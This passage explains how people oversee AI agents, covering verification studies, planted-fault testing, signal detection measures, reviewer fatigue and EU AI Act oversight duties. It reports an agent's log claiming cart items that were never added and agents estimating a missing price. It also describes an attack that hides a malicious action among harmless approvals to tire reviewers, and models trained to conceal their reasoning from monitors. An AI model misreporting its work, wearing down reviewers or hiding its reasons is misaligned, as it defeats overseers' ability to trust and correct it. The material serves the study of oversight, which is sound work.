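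Tang and colleagues argue that either the supervisor or the agent should be able to start a handover. Supervisors whose attention has narrowed may miss the right moment, and an agent that always takes the initiative will wear them out with requests.

### Three studies of checking finished work

When the agent finishes, the accountant has to decide whether its result is right. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues studied this step in three experiments with Magentic-UI. Each had twelve participants, all employees of a large technology firm who had used agents before.

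In the first study, participants ran three tasks at once using the system's ordinary display. The tasks were to add a pizza to an online cart, list the tuna appetisers on a website, and work out how much a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium. Participants could correct the agent as it worked. Among the attempts that finished, one of nine pizza orders, five of ten appetiser lists and ten of twelve aquarium calculations were wrong.

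The errors were small but changed the answer. In six aquarium runs, the agent couldn't find the child price, so it estimated one. Three participants noticed, but none of them reached the right figure. In the faulty pizza order, the agent's log listed three added items, but the cart contained only two. The participant had read the log and believed it. Another participant saw that the agent wasn't using the aquarium's official website and decided to trust it anyway.

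The second study tested three ways to shorten the trace. A *flowchart* showed the agent's main actions in order. A *citation* display explained the answer in a short text with links to screenshots. A *specification* listed the assumptions the agent had made and the requirements for the answer, with a tick beside each requirement it had met. Participants, eight of whom had taken part in the first study, judged finished answers and could still open the full trace.

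| Display | Correct judgements of wrong answers | Correct judgements of right answers | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 391 s |
| Citation | 52% | 83% | 390 s |
| Specification | 65% | 100% | 525 s |

The specification did best but took the longest. Each display had its own three tasks, so easier tasks may explain some of the difference. The participants' reasons are more informative. Six of them accepted wrong answers because the agent's process seemed reasonable, and a flowchart shows little else. He and colleagues had seen the same thing with plans, which people trusted because they looked logical. A sensible sequence of steps can still include an error, such as a price read from the wrong page.

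For the third study, the researchers combined the specification with the full trace. A green tick marked each requirement the agent had met, a yellow question mark each one it had left unknown, and a red cross each one it had contradicted. Clicking on a requirement took the participant to the highlighted evidence. Twelve new participants each judged four answers with this display and four with the original trace. Half the answers were wrong.

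| Measure | Original trace | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 72.9% | 77.1% |
| Average time, all answers | 233 s | 221 s |
| Average time when they caught an error | 271 s | 230 s |
| Confidence when they caught an error (1 to 7) | 3.54 | 4.23 |
| Confidence when they missed an error | 3.64 | 4.82 |
| Confidence when they accepted a right answer | 5.05 | 4.71 |

Accuracy rose by two judgements out of 48 with the new display, but participants didn't catch more errors. The published averages imply that they caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with both the original trace and the new display, and that the gain came from accepting two more right answers.

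It did seem to help them catch errors sooner, by 41 seconds. That is 0.65 standard deviations, although the 95% interval runs from 1.54 standard deviations faster to 0.12 slower. Their confidence when they missed errors rose more, by 0.85 standard deviations, with an interval from 0.01 to 1.88.

That rise removed a useful warning. With the original trace, people who accepted a wrong answer were noticeably less sure than people who accepted a right one, but with the new display the two groups were about equally sure. A firm that asked for a second opinion whenever a reviewer felt unsure would have caught some of the errors missed with the original trace, but this rule would have been little help with the new display. These averages are based on only 11 missed errors for each display.

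### Why a faster display did not catch more errors

The new display made the agent's evidence easier to find but didn't make it more accurate. The researchers wrote the annotations by hand and based them on the agent's own account, so if the agent wrongly claimed to have met a requirement, the participant saw a green tick. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suggest that these ticks may have contributed to the false confidence.

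Participants also checked the parts that were easy to check. Nine of the twelve checked the arithmetic and four checked whether screenshots matched the text, but participants often missed errors elsewhere in the process. For example, correct arithmetic gives the wrong saving if it uses an estimated price for a child's ticket.

The display also couldn't show what the agent had never looked for. One participant could confirm individual facts but had to trust that the search was complete. Every participant thought the agent hadn't been thorough enough on at least one task.

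The experiment may have hidden some benefit. Participants could use a web browser, and many redid the task themselves, which would make the results for the two displays more similar. People probably wouldn't redo the task in ordinary work, so a display that guides a quick check might help more there. It might also do more harm, because people would rely more on the ticks.

For the accountant, a list of requirements is still a good way to organise the check, provided each tick shows its source. "Agent reports that all credit notes are included" is weaker than "September's invoices in the accounts add up to the total in the email", which separate software has calculated from the original records. The list should also mark what nobody has checked. Three participants in the third study wanted to change requirements or assumptions and have the agent act on the change. This could help the accountant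 if she found that August's totals had left out VAT.

Some of the standards will be particular to the user. One participant in the first study accepted five tuna recipes out of six as good enough. An auditor couldn't accept a similar shortfall in her totals, but she might in a first list of possible duplicates.

### When there is too much to read

The agent can produce work faster than the accountant can check it. If she spent 221 seconds on each of September's 62 mismatches, the average time with the new display, she would need nearly four hours. People in that study still missed almost half the errors. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026), a study of 802 developers, examines the same imbalance in programming. In August 2026 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported that about 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files. Reading them at ten seconds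 each would take nearly 200 hours.

A summary can replace much of this reading when the reader needs to know what kind of work the agent did and where to look more closely. It is most useful if software compiles it from the actual calls and results. A summary written from the agent's own account would have repeated the mistake about the pizza order, because the log already contained that mistake. Even an accurate summary leaves things out, and the reader can't tell whether the omitted steps were harmless. A summary can therefore help the accountant find the evidence, but it can't replace the evidence when a decision depends on one detail.

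Sampling gives her some protection against those omissions. She decides on all 62 mismatches herself, which leaves the 338 invoices that find_invoice_mismatches counted as correctly paid. Suppose she picks 40 of these at random and compares them with the bank statement. If *w* of the 338 are wrong, the chance that her sample includes at least one of them is

1 − C(338 − *w*, 40) / C(338, 40).

A random sample of 40 of the 338 items has a 93% chance of including at least one wrong item if 20 are wrong, 47% if five are wrong and only 12% if one is. By the usual 5% standard, finding no errors in the sample doesn't rule out that as many as 22 of the 338 are wrong.

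Random sampling can therefore estimate how common an error is, but it can't reliably find a rare one. The check works better if she also picks some invoices of each unusual kind. A wrong rule for credit notes could affect every one of them, yet a random sample of 40 invoices might include only one or two. The scaffold should choose the random part of the sample, because the agent could favour the invoices it had handled most carefully.

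She should sample whole invoices and review everything the agent did to each, instead of sampling single entries in the trace. A single entry can look correct on its own, as the request to send report.csv did.

Neither method is suitable for actions where one mistake can cause serious harm. If the agent takes 200 actions and one of them sends raw rows outside the firm, a random sample of 20 has a 90% chance of missing it. Every outgoing message still needs an automatic check against the accountant's restriction, and the auditor's email needs her approval.

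## Testing whether people can oversee the agent

If the accountant refuses nothing during September's job, either every request was sound or she missed a bad one, and the firm can't tell which from the job alone. To find out whether she would refuse a bad request, the firm has to give her, or people like her, requests with known faults and count how many they catch.

### Planting known faults

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, call planted errors *canaries*. They suggest mixing them into an agent's output and responding to a missed one with a break, a change of task or more training. A designer who wants to compare two approval screens can use planted faults in a test session:

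1. The designer lists the ways a request could go wrong. For the auditor's email, these include a wrong recipient, a file of raw rows, and totals that count one supplier twice.
2. For each bad request, the designer writes a harmless twin, such as a report.csv that really contains only totals. Otherwise people could score well by refusing every file with that name.
3. The test software shuffles these requests among ordinary ones. It has no connection to the real mail server, so a wrong approval does no harm.
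4. The reviewer allows or refuses each request, says how confident she is, and answers a question about what the action would have done.
5. The designer counts refusals of bad requests and refusals of good requests separately.

Each reviewer should use only one of the screens, since she might recognise a fault on the second that she had already seen on the first. Some faults should target known weaknesses, for example by using violations that depend on a chain of several steps. Others should come with a false consequence statement, to test whether reviewers check it.

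The comprehension question helps distinguish someone who understood the problem from someone who refused on a hunch. Time and workload show how demanding the screen is to use. Hossain and colleagues measured workload with NASA-TLX, a standard six-item questionnaire covering factors including mental effort, time pressure and frustration.

They used the *Brier score* to compare confidence with accuracy. Suppose the accountant is 90% sure of a decision. If she is right, the decision scores (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01, and if she is wrong, it scores (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81. The Brier score is the average over all decisions, and a lower score is better.

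### Why satisfaction, speed and approval rates mislead

People may prefer a screen that makes them worse at oversight. In the consequence-statement study, the short description had the lowest workload score (27.3, compared with 43.0 for the consequence statement) and was the quickest to use, but it led to the most unsafe approvals. Mitchell and colleagues cite early evidence that users may dislike systems that reduce their overreliance on AI, so a satisfaction survey could favour a design that weakens oversight.

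When harmful requests are rare, the approval rate is a poor measure of how well a person reviews them. If 5 requests in 1,000 are harmful, a perfect reviewer approves 99.5% of all requests, and a person who approves everything without reading approves 100%. Overall accuracy has the same weakness, because the person who doesn't read is still right 99.5% of the time.

### Separating good judgement from a habit of refusing

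The share of bad requests that people refuse isn't enough by itself either, since anyone can reach 100% by refusing everything. Psychologists handle this problem with *signal detection theory*. In this model, each request arouses some degree of suspicion, and the reviewer refuses when her suspicion passes a threshold. Bad requests arouse more suspicion on average, but some good requests arouse more than some bad ones. A cautious reviewer has a low threshold, so she refuses more requests of both kinds.

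The *discrimination index*, *d′*, is the distance between the average suspicion for bad requests and for good ones, in standard deviations. It measures how well a reviewer tells them apart, whatever her threshold:

*d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*),

where *H* is the share of bad requests she refuses, *F* is the share of good requests she refuses, and *z* converts each share into a position on the standard normal curve. For example, *z*(0.5) is 0 and *z*(0.84) is about 1. Someone who refuses both kinds equally often has a *d′* of 0. Someone who refuses 90% of bad requests and 10% of good ones has a *d′* of about 2.6.

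With the short description, volunteers refused 54 of 120 unsafe actions and 10 of 120 legitimate ones. Their *d′* was therefore *z*(0.450) − *z*(0.083) = −0.126 + 1.383, or about 1.26. The same calculation for all four displays gives these results:

| Display | Unsafe actions refused | Legitimate actions refused | *d′* | Workload | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 45.0% | 8.3% | 1.26 | 27.3 | 0.210 |
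| Exact inputs | 56.7% | 10.0% | 1.45 | 31.6 | 0.187 |
| Full log | 67.5% | 12.5% | 1.60 | 44.3 | 0.164 |
| Consequence statement | 75.8% | 14.2% | 1.77 | 43.0 | 0.143 |

The richer displays helped people tell unsafe actions from legitimate ones, but they also made people more willing to refuse actions in general. Given their *d′* of 1.77, volunteers who saw the consequence statement would have refused about 65% of unsafe actions if they had refused only 8.3% of legitimate ones, the rate with the short description. So about 20 points of the 31-point rise in unsafe actions refused came from better discrimination, and 11 came from a lower threshold for refusing.

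These differences in *d′* are uncertain. The difference between the log and the consequence statement is 0.17, with a standard error of about 0.27. The difference between the short description and the consequence statement is 0.52, with a standard error of about 0.28. Both standard errors assume that every decision was independent. Decisions by the same person are unlikely to be fully independent, so the true uncertainty is probably greater.

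The Brier scores improved mostly because people made more correct decisions. With the consequence statement, they were right 80.8% of the time. Someone equally accurate who reported 80.8% confidence in every decision would score 0.155, only slightly worse than the actual score of 0.143. A designer should therefore also compare people's confidence when they are right with their confidence when they are wrong. That comparison exposed the false confidence in the verification studies with Magentic-UI.

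### Five harmful requests in a thousand

Half the requests in the study were unsafe. Suppose a firm instead has 1,000 requests, of which 5 are harmful, and its reviewers perform exactly as the volunteers did:

| Display | Harmful requests stopped, of 5 | Harmless requests refused, of 995 | Reviewing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 2.3 | 83 | 4.5 hours |
| Exact inputs | 2.8 | 100 | 6.5 hours |
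| Full log | 3.4 | 124 | 10.7 hours |
| Consequence statement | 3.8 | 141 | 9.2 hours |

Reviewers stop about two of the five harmful requests when they see the short description and about four when they see the consequence statement. For each additional harmful request they stop, they wrongly refuse about 38 more requests and spend about three more hours reviewing. The time estimates are rough and probably too low, because they are based on the median decision time, and a few slow decisions raise the average above the median.

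With either display, only about one refusal in 38 is correct, so a refusal should lead to a second look at the request instead of ending the job. This extra check may be worthwhile if a harmful request would leak a supplier's accounts, but it is hardly worthwhile if the request would misname a working file.

### What happens when faults are rare

The figures above are probably optimistic, because people behave differently when faults are rare. In visual search, such as looking for weapons in X-ray images of luggage, people tend to miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. Much of this effect seems to occur because screeners who have seen many harmless bags need stronger evidence before they stop one.

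Approving an agent's actions is a different task, but a similar change there would have a large effect. Suppose reviewers with the consequence statement keep their *d′* of 1.77 but become so used to harmless requests that they refuse only 2% of them. They would catch 39% of harmful requests, or about two of the five. Reviewers with the short description would catch 21%, or about one.

Anthropic's tester study fits this pattern. The testers blocked 13.6% of the dangerous commands. Claude Code's users refuse roughly 3% of requests in general, and if the testers refused harmless commands at the same rate, their *d′* was about 0.8. That would mean they missed dangerous commands partly because their threshold for refusing was high and partly because they had trouble recognising danger in unfamiliar code.

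Hossain and colleagues recommend that future studies vary how often violations occur. Realistically low rates require much more reviewing. Estimating a catch rate of about 76% to within 10 percentage points takes roughly 70 planted violations. Reviewers who spend 33 seconds on each request would need a little over an hour to make 140 decisions if half the requests are violations, but about 129 hours to make 14,000 decisions if 5 in 1,000 are. Researchers can divide that work among many reviewers, giving each one or two violations.

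### Long sessions and repeated checks

The consequence-statement study used 20-minute sessions, which can't show how people perform after two hours. A longer test should place equally difficult faults near the beginning and the end, and vary which faults come first for different people. The designer can then see whether people catch fewer faults late in the session, and whether a break restores their performance.

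A test should also cover attempts to tire the reviewer on purpose. Turan simulated an attacker who hides one malicious action among many harmless ones. When the system asked for approval of 88% of the harmless actions, the malicious one got through 40% of the time after only 50 harmless ones. When it asked for approval of 26%, the attack failed until the attacker had added about 100 harmless actions, but by about 250 that system did as badly as one that asked more often. Only a test with real reviewers could show how many harmless requests an attacker would need in practice.

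Between tests, a firm can watch for indirect signs that oversight is weakening. Mitchell and colleagues suggest tracking whether reviews get shorter while approvals stay constant, whether people disagree with the agent less over time, and whether they still ask for more information when the stakes rise. None of these signs is proof, since a practised reviewer may also work faster and a better agent gives reviewers less to reject. But when they appear, the firm can plant some faults and check whether reviewers catch them.

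Mitchell and colleagues warn that such monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance, and that people may change their behavior to score well on it. If the firm rewarded long reviews, for instance, the accountant could leave the request open while she made coffee.

Canaries work less well in a small firm. The accountant answers only two requests a month, so adding one planted fault each month would make a third of her requests bad, and she would soon expect it. Even if she caught all 12 in a year, the 95% upper confidence bound on her miss rate would be 22%. The firm would learn more from an occasional test session with several members of staff.

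### Do present designs ask too much of people?

Mitchell and colleagues object more broadly to how developers now design human oversight. They argue that an agent's user has to play several roles at once. The accountant wants September's accounts finished, but she also has to authorise actions, check the results, judge whether each step is safe and foresee where it might lead. Under that load, people tend to rely on quick rules, such as trusting a fluent explanation.

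Bainbridge argued that plant operators lose skill when they are out of practice. Mitchell and colleagues extend this point to people who supervise agents and conclude that "oversight degrades the overseer".

They also describe a possible feedback loop. Developers often use people's approvals to train or evaluate agents. If a tired person approves a plan without reading it, the developer may count that as a success. Training could then favour confident summaries that are easy to skim, which would encourage more careless approvals.

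The support for these claims is uneven. The paper argues for a position and reports no new experiment. Much of its evidence on lost skills comes from older automation and other uses of AI. One source is an early study of brain activity in people writing essays, which is weak evidence about checking invoices. The feedback loop is plausible, but Mitchell and colleagues present it as a risk, not as something researchers have observed in an agent.

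Mitchell and colleagues partly agree with the argument that better displays will solve the problem, but they point out that explanations can be wrong or can lead people to settle on an opinion before they have formed their own. They propose having people record their own view before seeing the agent's recommendation. A display also can't cure exhaustion or teach someone accounting. The consequence-statement study partly supports both sides, since people did better with more evidence but still approved about a quarter of unsafe actions.

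Automated review addresses fatigue better, because software doesn't tire. Anthropic's automated reviewer caught most of the dangerous commands that the company's testers missed. Mitchell and colleagues recommend automatic checks wherever no judgement is needed. But a person who sees only the few cases the software refers to her gets little practice, and she may not notice when the software makes mistakes.

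Designers can also ask people to make fewer but more important decisions, as with the accountant's two requests a month. Mitchell and colleagues largely agree, proposing limits within which the agent can act alone and reviews of related actions in one batch. This leaves people more attention for each decision but doesn't preserve the skill they need to make it, so Mitchell and colleagues also want people to do the underlying task regularly without AI. The accountant could reconcile one supplier's invoices by hand each month. They also recommend choosing reviewers who don't benefit from approval, so a colleague with no deadline to meet could release the auditor's email.

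The remaining dispute is whether people will learn to supervise agents, as they learned to judge search results. Mitchell and colleagues answer that people using a search engine evaluate results, whereas people supervising an agent have to authorise actions while its plan is changing. The difference is real, but it doesn't show that people can't learn the new task. A firm could test this by planting faults for staff to catch when they start supervising an agent and again a year later, and comparing their results with those of colleagues who still do the work by hand.

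### What the EU AI Act asks for

The European Union's AI Act turns human oversight into a legal duty, but only for systems it classes as high-risk. The European Commission's *Article 14*, the law's text as amended in July 2026, requires developers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. This includes suitable interface tools. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people in charge must be able to:

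- understand what the system can and can't do, and watch for anomalies
- remain aware of *automation bias*, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or override or reverse its output
- interrupt it with a stop button or similar control that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

The oversight must suit the system's risks, autonomy and context. The developer can build the measures into the system or specify measures for the organisation that uses it to carry out. For remote biometric identification, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with possible exceptions for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum.

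These duties do not apply yet. The July amendment postponed the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) lists examples of such systems, including those used in employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement. The rules for high-risk AI in regulated products, such as machinery, toys and lifts, start on 2 August 2028, according to the CADE Project's *AI Omnibus enters into force across the European Union*. An agent that only reconciles invoices probably falls outside both groups, but one that assesses loan applicants could fall under the credit rules.

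Article 14 requires effective oversight but sets no minimum catch rate. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) compares two ways of checking compliance. An auditor with a checklist could confirm that staff have been trained and told about automation bias, and that a stop button exists, but a firm whose staff approve everything could pass all of these checks. An experiment would show whether staff detect faulty outputs and intervene, but it takes time and expertise, and the results may not apply to another workplace. Langer and colleagues suggest combining the two, for example by running an experiment when the checklist leaves doubt.

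The clause on automation bias is particularly hard to enforce. A person can know that people trust computers too readily and still do so herself. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation bias in the AI Act*, argue that the law, by focusing on developers, doesn't adequately address how design and context cause the bias. The firm using a system decides how many requests each person handles and how much time she has, and both can affect how carefully she reads.

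### Questions for further research

Researchers need to study oversight in everyday use, where people choose their own settings and their habits change over months, and find out which controls still work there. They also need to verify the AI systems that supervise other AI systems. A firm can start by planting faults for both its staff and its automated reviewer, and checking whether they miss the same ones.

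Supervisors and automated monitors can use an agent's written reasoning to follow its work only if that reasoning accurately reflects why the agent acted. Training can teach a model to hide its real reasons, so researchers need ways to keep the reasoning readable and truthful. Until they have them, a test of oversight should include cases in which the agent gives a convincing explanation that its recorded actions contradict.
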